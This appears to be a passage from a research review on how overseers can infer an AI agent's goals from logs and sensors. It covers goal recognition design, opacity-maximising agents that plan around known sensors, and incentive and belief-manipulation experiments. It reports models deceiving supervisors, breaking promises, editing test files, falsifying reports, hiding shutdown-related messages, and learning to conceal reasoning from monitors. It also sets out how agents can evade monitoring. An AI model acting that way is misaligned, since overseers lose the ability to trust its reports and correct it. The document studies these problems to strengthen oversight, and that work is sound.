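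How much a vague entry hinders goal recognition depends on which detail it omits. In 20 logistics problems, the average worst case was 1 step with a complete record and 1.2 when some loading and unloading went unrecorded. It stayed at 1.2 when the remaining entries named only the vehicle or parcel involved, but rose to 13 when they named only the type of action, such as "drive" or "fly". By analogy, a log that lists which files an agent touched might be far more useful than one that counts reads and writes, if the rival goals involve different files.

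When each entry could be of either kind, the worst case was also 13. Because the calculation uses the less helpful entry every time, regardless of its probability, a sensor that fails once in a million readings scores the same as one that fails half the time. For noisy logs, mutual information or expected loss gives a fairer comparison.

### When actions can go wrong

Chance can also affect what the agent does. In a 2020 survey, also titled *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas revisit the airport example and assume that passengers reach their intended square only 80% of the time. A step to the right may then be an accident, so one barrier no longer guarantees that the first step reveals the goal.

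In *Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design*, Wayllace, Keren and colleagues study agents whose actions have random outcomes. The observer can't see these actions. It sees only when the agent moves from one zone to another, and it can't tell apart places within the same zone. Because outcomes are random, they measure the expected number of steps before the goal is clear, assuming the agent follows the plan that keeps it hidden longest. The observer can refine a sensor to distinguish one place from the rest of its zone.

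The tests covered 40 problems in five domains, including one in which an attacker moves through a computer network. A single sensor refinement or action removal reduced the measure in 83.3% of cases, and two changes, of the same or different kinds, did so in 97.2%. Refinement helped in 78.9% of cases and removal in 56.8%. The largest reductions were from 79 steps to 38 with refinement and from 79 to 48 with removal.

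Part of refinement's advantage comes from the test design, because the researchers first blurred the sensors and then let the algorithm undo some of the blurring. The calculations are also slow. With three changes allowed, they finished within two days for only 64% of the problems, although the largest model had just 16,376 states.

### Changing what the agent knows

An observer can sometimes separate two goals by giving the agent information. *Information Shaping for Enhanced Goal Recognition of Partially-Informed Agents* (Keren, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid with hidden pits and monsters, which the agent can sense only from a neighbouring square. Before the observer reveals anything, an agent with either goal may start by moving up, and the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. If the observer truthfully reveals that a certain square is safe, an agent with the second goal moves right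 instead, so the first step reveals the agent's goal.

Revealing another safe square, or telling the agent everything, makes the upward route attractive again and returns the figure to 4. Giving the agent more information can therefore increase the worst case, which giving the observer more information can never do. Across seven domains, one or two well-chosen disclosures reduced the average by about 0.1 to 4 steps.

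### A test with people

All the results so far come from simulated agents that plan well. People don't always take the shortest route, and computing the exact measure for every possible change takes too long in large environments. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) address both problems in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*. They train a neural network on about 150,000 random grids to estimate worst-case distinctiveness from the layout, given a model of how the agent behaves. An optimisation algorithm then uses the network's estimates to decide which squares to block or unblock. On grids of 169 squares, the older exact methods couldn't finish a single case within an hour.

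To learn how people behave, the researchers paid 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to each play 15 navigation games on grids of 36 squares. A model trained on their moves predicted 84% of the moves of workers left out of the training data, compared with 71% for a model that assumed people take the shortest route.

A second study, again with 200 workers, used 30 grids with two possible goals each. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to the original grids or to one of three redesigned sets. A greedy algorithm produced one set, and the new method produced the other two, assuming either that people take the shortest route or that they follow the learned model of behaviour. Each worker had to reach a randomly assigned goal. In the grids designed with the learned model, workers with different goals shared the fewest moves, and a Bayesian algorithm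 that saw only the first part of each route inferred the goal most accurately. Kasumba and colleagues show the gain in accuracy in a graph but don't summarise it as a number.

This is good evidence that a design can work on people who were not part of the model's training data. It is weaker evidence about small changes, since the budget allowed 20 changes to a grid of 36 squares. The Bayesian algorithm used the same model of behaviour that had shaped the winning grids, which may have favoured them, though the count of shared moves doesn't have this problem. The workers had no reason to disguise their goals, and the screen showed the other goal as an ordinary blocked square. The observer saw every move, so the study tests how to arrange an environment, not where to put sensors.

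### Deciding where to look next

The designs above are fixed before the agent starts, but in active goal recognition the observer chooses where to look while the agent acts. Zhang and colleagues also simulated an observer that moves around and sees a five-by-five patch of squares in front of it.

The observer keeps a probability for every combination of the agent's position and goal. At each step, it works out where an agent with each goal would probably have moved, then applies Bayes' rule to what it sees. As with the untriggered monitor, an empty view counts as evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that goals A, B and C are equally likely, and that the agent has a 90% chance of being in a certain corridor by now if its goal is A and a 10% chance if its goal is B or C. If the observer looks and finds the corridor empty, the probability of A falls from 33% to 5%, and B and C rise to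 47% each. This update requires the observer to know that it looked at the right time and that the sensor was working.

The observer doesn't know the agent's true goal, so it can't directly choose the move that would maximise its confidence in that goal. Zhang and colleagues use the expected confidence instead, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the goals. In the corridor example, this is 0.33 before the observer looks and averages 0.54 afterwards. One version of the observer plans ahead by simulating possible futures and adds a term for uncertainty about the agent's position. A simpler version always heads for the agent's most likely position.

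There were three candidate goals, and the agent followed private preferences that could make its route look odd. The table shows how often the observer gave the true goal a probability above 50% by the end of the run.

| Observer | Small grid, near start | Small grid, far start | Large grid, near start | Large grid, far start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches, then follows | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
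| Heads for likeliest position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Plans ahead | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

The choice of where to look clearly matters, but the effect of movement alone is smaller than the differences in the table, because the first two observers also used the weaker inference method that ignores empty views. The planner did badly when the agent started far away on a large grid. It looked only about four steps ahead there, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it seldom reached a future in which it saw the agent. Recognition also tended to come late. Even in its best setting, the planner settled on the true goal with an average of 51% of the run remaining, counting failures as zero.

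### Adding a third goal

Almost every experiment in this section gave the observer two or three candidate goals and an accurate model of how the agent would pursue each one. Under those conditions, a single well-placed sensor can be as useful as a complete record. The truck example shows how much this depends on the list of candidate goals. Suppose the agent might have a third goal, to deliver A to place 2 and B to place 3 and leave C where it is. An agent with this goal also loads B, drives to place 2 and drives on to place 3. The sensor on B can't distinguish this agent from one with the one-way goal, so the worst case goes back to 8 and the observer needs another sensor, on parcel C.

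A language-model agent with open-ended goals makes this much harder. Nobody can list all the goals it might have or the shortest plan for each, and it may approach the same task differently every time. Like the two-copy test, worst-case distinctiveness ignores probabilities, so it is of little use when an agent with either goal might do almost anything. None of these experiments tested such an agent, so they don't show that the gains would carry over. The method is easier to defend for a narrow question with a short list of plans, such as which log entry would first distinguish an agent copying a customer database from one backing it up.

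## Agents that adapt to what is recorded

The results so far mostly concern agents that behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. An agent that knows what the overseer records may behave differently if it benefits from the overseer misjudging its goal. In the coding example, suppose the grade-seeking agent cuts the rate at which it opens the grading script from 60% to 10%, the same as an honest agent's. The file log then provides 0 bits of information about the goal, even though it still lists every file correctly.

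An overseer who doesn't notice the change is worse off than one with no log. After ten runs with one opening, an overseer who started from even odds would put the odds at about 250 to 1 in favour of working software, even though the record is no evidence either way.

A field's usefulness depends on how much the agent must give up to change what the field shows. If the agent can't pass some tasks without reading the script, it has to accept lower grades to look innocent, so the file log is still partly useful.

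### The overseer moves first

Game theorists call this kind of situation a Stackelberg game: one side commits to a choice and the other responds to it. Here the overseer chooses an observation function O that fits the budget. The agent, knowing O, chooses a policy π. The overseer should therefore judge each log by what it reveals after the agent's response:

max over O of min over π of I(goal; record), subject to c(O) ≤ L and V(π) ≥ δ

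V(π) is the agent's return (the total reward it expects), and δ is the lowest return it will accept. The formula assumes that the agent can't alter the record afterwards. A 2026 incident in which transcripts were altered showed that an overseer can't rely on this assumption.

*A Game-theoretic Framework for Security-aware Sensor Placement Problem in Networked Control Systems* (2018) solves a game in which a detector places sensors on a network and an attacker then decides where to attack. An equilibrium always exists if the detector commits first, but may not exist if both sides choose at once.

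Economists study a related problem called information design, in which one party chooses what signal another will receive, knowing that the receiver will draw conclusions from it. The design is a channel, a rule that gives the probability of each signal for each underlying fact. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an agent whose behaviour is itself part of the channel. In the channel from goal to record, the agent decides how its goal affects events, and an overseer decides how those events affect the record.

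### A sensor that never triggers

In an invented example, a robot wants to reach either the workshop, where its owner sent it, or an archive it should not enter. The two goals are equally likely. If it wants the workshop, it always takes the north corridor. If it wants the archive, it scores 10 points by taking the south corridor, 8 by going north and cutting through a passage, and 3 by going north and taking a long detour.

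The overseer has a sensor in the south corridor. If the robot doesn't know about the sensor, the overseer can identify its goal from a single run. If it does know, it can hide its goal by taking the passage instead, which loses it 2 points. If the overseer adds a sensor in the passage, the only unrecorded way to the archive is the long one, and the robot loses 7 points by hiding its goal.

The robot can also hide its goal in only some runs, to keep its average score above a minimum. The table shows how uncertain an overseer remains about the goal when they know how often the robot hides it.

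| Lowest average score the robot accepts | South sensor only | South and passage sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 9 | 0.69 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 8 | 1 bit | 0.49 bits |
| 6 | 1 bit | 0.74 bits |
| 3 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With a minimum of 9 and only the south sensor, for example, a robot that wants the archive can use the passage half the time. The sensor then triggers in a quarter of all runs, and each trigger shows that the robot wants the archive. In the other three quarters, the probability that it wants the archive is one third. The remaining uncertainty is 0.92 bits in those runs and 0.69 bits on average over all runs. With both sensors, the robot can hide in only one run in seven.

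The passage sensor would look useless in a test on an unaware robot, which never uses the passage. It is also useless by itself with an aware robot, which would take the unwatched south corridor instead. With a minimum score of 8, each sensor alone provides 0 bits and the two together provide 0.51 bits, so greedy selection gives no basis for choosing either one first.

Once both sensors are in place and the robot knows about them, the passage sensor never triggers. Someone who deleted log fields that never show anything would remove this sensor's field, and hiding would again lose the robot only 2 points.

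*A Unified Framework for Joint Sensor Placement and Scheduling for Intrusion Detection* (2026) scores a set of sensors by the outcome of a game against an intruder who adapts. It proves that this score is weakly submodular, meaning that adding sensors gives approximately diminishing returns, so greedy placement still has a performance guarantee. This guarantee is weak for sensors that, like the two above, are useful only together.

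### How much an agent can hide

Shi, Bu and Fu (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes*, work out the agent's side of this game. They measure opacity by the entropy that remains after the observer has seen the record, rather than by whether the observer can ever be certain, and the agent solves

maximise H(Z | Y), subject to V(π) ≥ δ

where Z is the secret and Y is the record. The observer is as well informed as possible, knowing the environment, the observation function and even the agent's policy.

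The algorithm combines the two aims into one sum, H(Z | Y) + λ(V(π) − δ). It repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase the sum, and raises the weight λ whenever the return is below the minimum. Ordinary planning software needs a score for each step, but the entropy H(Z | Y) depends on the whole record and doesn't split into such scores. Shi, Bu and Fu therefore derive a way to calculate how a small change in the policy would affect the entropy.

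In their simulation, a robot moves for ten steps on a grid of 36 squares and must earn a return of at least 0.3. Four sensors each cover part of the grid and detect the robot 90% of the time when it is in range. When the secret was whether the robot ended on one of a certain set of squares, the algorithm left the observer with 0.930 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1, while the robot earned a return of 0.328. By Fano's inequality, which links uncertainty to the chance of error, even an ideal observer would guess wrong at least 34% of the time.

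When the secret was which of four corners the robot had started from, only 0.329 of the 2 bits of uncertainty remained, and the robot's return was 0.301. The robot chooses where it ends but not where it starts, and the sensors give different readings for different corners from the outset. This suggests that an overseer should value records of things the agent can't influence, such as the state of the files before it began work.

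Planned hiding was far more effective than erratic behaviour. A robot that only acted more randomly left less than 0.4 bits of uncertainty about its final square, and when it acted very randomly, its return fell below the minimum. A log that works well for identifying an erratic agent's goal may therefore work poorly when the agent plans around what is recorded.

Memory can help an agent hide more. In a small example from the 2025 paper by Shi and colleagues, a policy that uses the past can leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty, while the best policy that uses only the current state leaves about 0.41 by their formula. An overseer who tests a log only against agents without memory will overestimate how much it reveals.

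These experiments give single points on the trade-off between return and opacity. Udupa and Fu (2024) trace more of the curve in *Planning with Probabilistic Opacity and Transparency*. Their robot has to reach a power plant, and its secret is whether it has also visited both a data centre and the control centre. They count a run as opaque if another run with the opposite answer could have left the same record.

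| Required chance of reaching the plant | Most runs the robot can make opaque |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 60% | 53% |
| 70% | 46% |
| 80% | 34% |
| 95% | 11% |

The robot has fewer ways to hide when it has to achieve more. The sensors also make a difference. At the 40% requirement, removing a camera drone raised the share of opaque runs from 68% to 71%, while removing one fixed sensor raised it to 80%. Sending the drone over a larger area lowered the share to 62%. An overseer could run comparisons like these before buying anything, to learn which sensors matter against an agent that adapts.

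### Agents that make themselves clear

Udupa and Fu call a run transparent if every run that could have left the same record has the same answer to the secret question. All other runs are opaque, so the same calculation finds the most transparent policy if it minimises opacity instead of maximising it.

In a seven-state example with a required success rate of 40% and the same observation function throughout, an agent revealed its secret in 30% of runs when it tried to hide it, about 73% when it acted at random, and 98% when it tried to reveal it. A company that tests its logs only on a well-behaved agent could therefore greatly overestimate how often they would reveal the secret of an agent trying to hide it.

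An overseer who wants an agent to make its goal clear may also have to accept slower or less reliable work. On a larger grid, the share of runs that the agent could make transparent fell from 88% to 12% as the required success rate rose from 40% to 95%.

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) treats hiding a goal and making it clear as versions of one planning problem. An agent that wants to hide its goal looks for a plan whose record fits at least k goals, and one that wants to be understood looks for a plan whose record fits at most j. A robot building a chair can make its goal clear by starting with the seat or the back, because legs might belong to a table. The general problem is EXPSPACE-complete, as is checking opacity when several automata run together.

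An agent can also choose where to be seen or what to say. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes an agent that is not always visible and picks a path on which the observer can see it. In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), an agent describes its plan by first stating whatever is most informative to the observer about its intention. Participants guessed the robot's goal much faster when it described its plan in this order.

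An agent's signals about its goal are evidence only if an agent with a different goal would not send them. A grade-seeking agent can also say that it wants working software. An overseer can rely more on a signal that a grade-seeking agent would have a reason not to send, such as a thorough set of tests that the agent wrote and its own code then failed.

### Choosing what to reveal and what to record

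The observer can use the same mathematics with the sign reversed. *Active Perception with Initial-State Uncertainty* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies an observer who chooses which sensor to query at each step to minimise the entropy of a hidden starting state. The paper mentions intent recognition as an application, since the goal can be part of that state. The algorithm lowers the probability of query sequences that tend to leave the observer uncertain. But the observed system doesn't react, so the result is the best way to watch one fixed policy, and the observer has to recalculate if the agent adapts.

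In *Synthesis of Dynamic Masks for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Stochastic Systems*, Udupa, Shi and Fu (2025) let a third party control the record. A dynamic mask is a rule for deciding, as a run proceeds, which sensor readings to withhold from an outside observer. An overseer might need one when sharing logs with a contractor who shouldn't learn a customer's secrets.

In the main simulation, a robot delivers equipment in a drug research facility. A competitor can read the sensors and wants to know whether the robot ended its run in one of three laboratories. The facility can mask one sensor at a time, at a cost, and the competitor sees which one is masked. Before seeing any readings, the competitor has 0.90 bits of uncertainty about whether the robot ended in one of those laboratories.

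| Rule for masking | Uncertainty left | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mask nothing | 0.17 bits | 0 |
| Mask the laboratory's sensor when the robot may be about to enter | 0.18 bits | 14 |
| Best rule found, budget of 35 | 0.53 bits | 34 |
| Best rule found, budget of 70 | 0.65 bits | 61 |

Masking only the obviously sensitive reading achieved almost nothing, presumably because the robot's destination was already clear from earlier readings. A company that deletes a customer's name from a log but keeps the rest may protect that customer just as poorly. The same result helps an overseer trying to infer a goal, since losing the final entry may not matter much.

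Chosen gaps raised the competitor's uncertainty far more than random ones did. When the chance that a sensor detected the robot fell from 85% to 75%, the uncertainty without masking rose by only 0.014 bits. The masking rule with a budget of 35 raised it by 0.36 bits, even though it hid at most one sensor at a time. It is therefore important for an overseer to know whether the agent could have influenced when gaps in the log occurred.

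An overseer could reverse the objective and look for the recording rule that leaves the least uncertainty about the goal for a given amount of storage. The masking rule uses the robot's true position, which the facility knows, but an overseer who is still trying to find out what an agent is doing can base the rule only on what the log has shown so far. Many overseers also need to make some facts clear to an observer while hiding others, a case that Udupa and colleagues leave to future work.

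### Adaptation without intent

Training can adapt an agent's behaviour to what is recorded, even if the agent doesn't know about the record or want to mislead anyone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of runs, and training makes the model more likely to behave in the ways they prefer. If they see only part of each run, training rewards whatever looks good in that part.

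Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a theorem about this. Let J be the true average value of a policy's runs and J_obs the value that evaluators would assign from what they see. With unlimited feedback, standard training finds a policy that maximises J_obs. Suppose that this policy isn't truly the best, and that the best policy doesn't maximise J_obs. If each state always leaves the same observation, then compared with the best policy, the trained one must show at least one of two faults:

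- Deceptive inflation: evaluators overestimate its runs by more on average, and it looks better to them.
- Overjustification: evaluators underestimate its runs by less on average, but its true value is lower.

The main step of the proof compares J_obs − J for the trained policy and the best policy. This difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its difference must be larger. The trained policy must therefore have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

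In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluators see only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log might mean that it didn't attempt an installation or that the installation failed. If the evaluators aren't suspicious enough of empty logs, training favours suppressing errors. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the evaluators are too suspicious of a missing message, training favours long, detailed logs that the evaluators would rather not read. More logging is therefore not a complete remedy, because an agent can learn to produce log entries for their own sake.

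The problem disappears if the evaluators know the agent's exact policy and reason perfectly, because J_obs then equals J. Shi, Bu and Fu give their observer this knowledge, but no real evaluator has it. A more modest remedy is to make the training algorithm account for what evaluators can't see. This led to the best policy in three of four simulated cases where ordinary training failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth case, the evaluators' feedback was not enough to identify what they wanted.

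Reasoning text is subject to the same pressure. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make the reasoning less revealing while the misbehaviour continues.

### Keeping records out of training

An overseer can protect a recorded field by never using it to reward or penalise the agent. Training then puts no direct pressure on the agent to change what the field shows. The protection is partial, because habits learned elsewhere in training may carry over to it. For example, an agent that learns to write reassuring final reports may also start to write reassuring notes to itself.

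This conflicts with the obvious response to Lang and colleagues, which is to show evaluators more. A field used in the feedback can't fully serve as an independent check on it. A sensible way to divide the fields is by how hard they are to fake. The actual state of the files after a run is a good candidate for feedback, because the easiest way to make working software appear there may be to write it. Reasoning text is a better candidate to keep out of training, because a model can change this text without changing what it does.

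Developers can also undo the protection of a reserved log without training on it directly. Suppose they use the log to check each new model, discard any that fails and train another. If the training process always produces grade-seeking models and the check misses one in ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten models will pass. The developers would then release a grade-seeking model that they had selected for passing the check. They should therefore count the failed attempts and treat them as evidence about the training process.

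### Whether to disclose what is recorded

An agent can't plan around a sensor it doesn't know about. *Synthesis of Proactive Sensor Placement In Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (2022) models this as a Stackelberg game in which some sensors are hidden, so the attacker plans with incomplete knowledge of the defences. In the two-corridor example, suppose the robot will accept an average score of 8 and knows only about the south sensor. It will always use the passage, and a hidden sensor there will always identify it. If the robot knows about both sensors, 0.49 bits of uncertainty remain.

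But a hidden sensor doesn't deter the robot, which is already on its way to the archive when the overseer finds out. The sensor may not stay secret either. An overseer who acts on the record reveals that it exists, and later language models may be trained on text that describes it. The overseer may not notice that robots have learned about the passage sensor, because it would stop triggering whether they had become honest or found another route. Secrecy also conflicts with the interest that customers and employees have in knowing what a company stores about them, and it prevents outside auditors from checking the log.

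For these reasons, an overseer should choose a log that would still be useful if the agent knew all about it, and treat any secrecy as a bonus. The timing of the recording is worth keeping secret. Security agencies use this approach for airport patrols, where the defender commits to probabilities and randomises the schedule. Suppose the robot loses 5 points if it is identified. Taking the south corridor is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 points, and using the passage is worth 8 − 5p, where p is the chance that the passage sensor is on. If p is above 60%, the passage is worth less to the robot than the corridor. The overseer can announce this probability to everyone, including the robot, and draw a new schedule if the current one leaks.

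## Changing the situation so that different goals produce different records

When two goals lead an agent to do the same things in every ordinary task, the overseer has to create a situation where the goals conflict, as the company does by planting a mistake in a test. This puts into practice the theorems about observing an agent in several environments.

Such a change, or intervention, helps much more if the log shows where the overseer made it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two goals are equally likely at the start and that both agents pass 90% of ordinary tasks. In tasks with a faulty test, the agent that wants working software passes 20% and the grade-seeking agent passes 80%. The company plants faults in a random tenth of all tasks. If the log marks those tasks, the test results give an average of 0.028 bits of information about the goal per task. If it doesn't, the overseer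 can compare only the overall pass rates, 83% and 89%, and the average falls to about 0.005 bits.

The overseer also needs to run the unchanged tasks for comparison. An agent that fails eight of ten tasks with faulty tests may be refusing to fit its code to a mistake, or it may find the tasks too hard. Running the same ten tasks with correct tests shows which. Investigators of a past incident can make a similar comparison by restarting the model from a saved point with one detail edited. The log should also show whether the agent ever opened the faulty test, since an agent that never saw the mistake didn't have to choose between passing the test and writing correct code.

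The change has to be one that would lead agents with the rival goals to behave differently. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown. The model may care little about surviving, or it may be reluctant to disturb any process that people have set up. Further shutdown tests might never separate these explanations. The paper suggests comparing situations where interfering would change the outcome with situations where it wouldn't, because a model that wants to survive has less reason to interfere when doing so would achieve nothing.

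### Payments that pull agents apart

An observer with an accurate model of each candidate type of agent can calculate which change would separate them best. In *Active Inference through Incentive Design in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) have the observer, whom they call the leader, offer extra rewards for taking certain actions in certain places. The offer is the same for every type, but different types respond differently. For example, if one agent values a flag at 1 and another values it at 0.5, a reward of 0.7 for going elsewhere instead will tempt only the second.

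The leader solves

minimise over x: H(T | O) + λh(x), where each type responds to x with its best policy

Here x is the list of payments, T is the agent's type, O is the sequence of sensor readings, h(x) is the cost of the payments and λ sets how much that cost matters. The sensors stay fixed, so the leader can reduce the entropy only by changing what the agent does. Each type follows an entropy-regularised policy, like the agent in the two rooms, and therefore has exactly one response to any set of payments. The algorithm computes how a small change in each payment would shift every type's behaviour, and adjusts the payments step by step until no small change helps, though a very different set of payments might still be better.

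Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, describe the experiment more fully. An agent moves around a grid of 100 squares with 12 flags, 20 obstacles and 12 sensors. Each sensor detects whether the agent is in its area but misses it 5% of the time. The agent is equally likely to be any of five types:

| Type | Chance of slipping sideways | Reward for a yellow flag | Reward for a red flag | Penalty per step |
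|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 15% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The leader could offer payments on 20 randomly chosen squares, with a separate amount for each of the four directions. Without payments, the sensor readings left 2.05 bits of uncertainty about the type, out of a possible 2.32. The algorithm arrived at payments totalling 5.26, which cut the uncertainty to 0.87 bits. With λ at 0.1, the quantity it minimised fell from 2.05 to 1.39.

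Wei and colleagues then simulated 100 runs of each type and compared the leader's guesses with the true types. Without payments, types 0, 2 and 4 left similar records, and the leader tended to label all three as type 2. Its guesses for type 1 were almost evenly divided among the five types. With payments, the average share of correct guesses rose from 28.7% to 57.1%, compared with 20% for blind guessing. The leader drew each guess at random, in proportion to the probability it assigned to each type, so always choosing the most likely type should do better.

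Types 0 and 1 value the flags equally but differ in how often they slip and in the penalty they incur for each step, so part of the improvement may come from telling clumsy agents from precise ones rather than identifying their goals. The leader also knew exactly how each type would respond to every payment, which nobody knows about a language model.

A badly chosen incentive can even make agents with different goals behave the same way. If the company promised full marks for reporting a faulty test, the agent that wants working software and the one that wants the grade would probably both report it. An agent might also turn down an incentive to avoid revealing its type. The method doesn't account for this because it assumes that agents care only about their rewards, not about what the leader learns.

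### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

An experimenter can also leave the rewards alone and change what the agent believes about them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes language models' beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. The study was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model should behave like one that does what its developers intend, unless it believes that the grader rewards something else.

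Stating the conflict in the prompt is unreliable because a model may not believe it or may see it as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 saw it as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. That choice is hard to interpret, because a reward-seeking model might also side with the user if it thought the real graders would reward doing so.

The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, further training a model on invented documents that portray a world where the desired belief is true. They trained each model on about 9,200 documents, including style guides, training manuals and transcripts of company meetings. The documents described what different parties prefer but not how AI models behave, because a model might simply copy the behaviour.

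Teaching one preference at a time failed. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional European law favouring a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. In the final design, each set of documents therefore gives two parties opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

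grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the alternative

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds to compare very common styles with rare ones.

The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, European law. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers tested four checkpoints (saved versions of the model), from early to late in one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three styles and two directions, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations.

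On average across the evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so a general tendency to obey whatever the documents describe doesn't explain the trend. The trend was clear on short Python exercises but uncertain on a set of longer ones. When the coding task came with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

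### A promise the model could break

Quotation marks have little to do with safety, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completion at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The model then received a coding task that it could complete only with a restricted tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and then broke it.

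| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise, but multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. In a transcript the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its code would fail the grader's tests if it admitted defeat, and decided to deceive the supervisor. The same pattern appeared in a second evaluation, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to a regulator.

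Before this training, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its original level, a side effect that can be seen only by comparison with the unchanged model. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made promises more salient, whichever party valued them.

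The researchers tested the method on two models known to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both on programming tasks by rewarding any solution that passed the tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. On short Python exercises, the average grader gap for one of the styles was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the training had less effect on the Kimi model. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain these increases.

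Another check gave less clear results. The researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method identified the right party for each version. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers explain that this version's training was the weakest and that the original model already favoured the grader. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation only after seeing the result. The gap is therefore more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for deciding which party a single model serves.

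### Varying twelve factors at once

The belief experiment changes one thing and tests for a large response. Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, instead varied 12 features of a situation independently and estimated the effect of each. They ran 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces, with 628,653 runs in total. Each workplace gave the model an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning something the people involved would disapprove of. For example, a model sorting messages for a chief executive could hide one that recommended shutting the model down.

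Six of the factors were strategic, in that they affected whether misbehaving would serve the model's aims:

- whether the instructions gave the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicted with the company's
- whether the model faced replacement or another threat
- whether people would review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned act would have its intended effect
- whether its reasoning was private

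Three of the other six were instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, to act independently, and to reason in a certain way. The remaining three were the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning.

The analysis used logistic regression:

log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b depends on the model and the workplace, and each c gives the effect of one factor's setting. The regression was Bayesian, with a broad prior for every effect, and produced a range of plausible values for each. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 33% to 50%, because each roughly doubles the odds.

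To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much the strategic factors improved the fit, averaging the gain from adding them before the other factors and the gain from adding them after. The strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the improvement that all 12 factors produced. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30% and 70%. This doesn't mean that half of the misbehaviour was strategic. In spot checks, even a larger regression that included details of each workplace captured only about half of the variation that the settings could explain. The researchers find it unclear what to infer from the share.

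The individual effects are more useful to an overseer. When giving the model a goal or creating a conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Whether the act would work, the factor closest to the proposed shutdown test, made little difference. The researchers take this as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the misbehaviour. However, the hints that an act would fail were often subtle, while several paragraphs might describe a goal conflict, and the researchers didn't check systematically whether the models had noticed the hints.

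A large change in behavior can also have an innocent cause. In one workplace, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often didn't when there was one. The transcripts show that they often asked the user for clarification first, which a tenser situation might justify. Counts alone would suggest that they were pursuing the goal in their instructions, so the overseer needs to store whether the agent complied and, if it didn't, what it did instead.

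Järviniemi and colleagues say that they had no explicit account of what the models believed or wanted, so their results provide no direct evidence about whether the models are misaligned. To infer goals from such data, an overseer would first have to work out what pattern of responses each hypothesis about the goals predicts.

### Whether the intervention changes the goal

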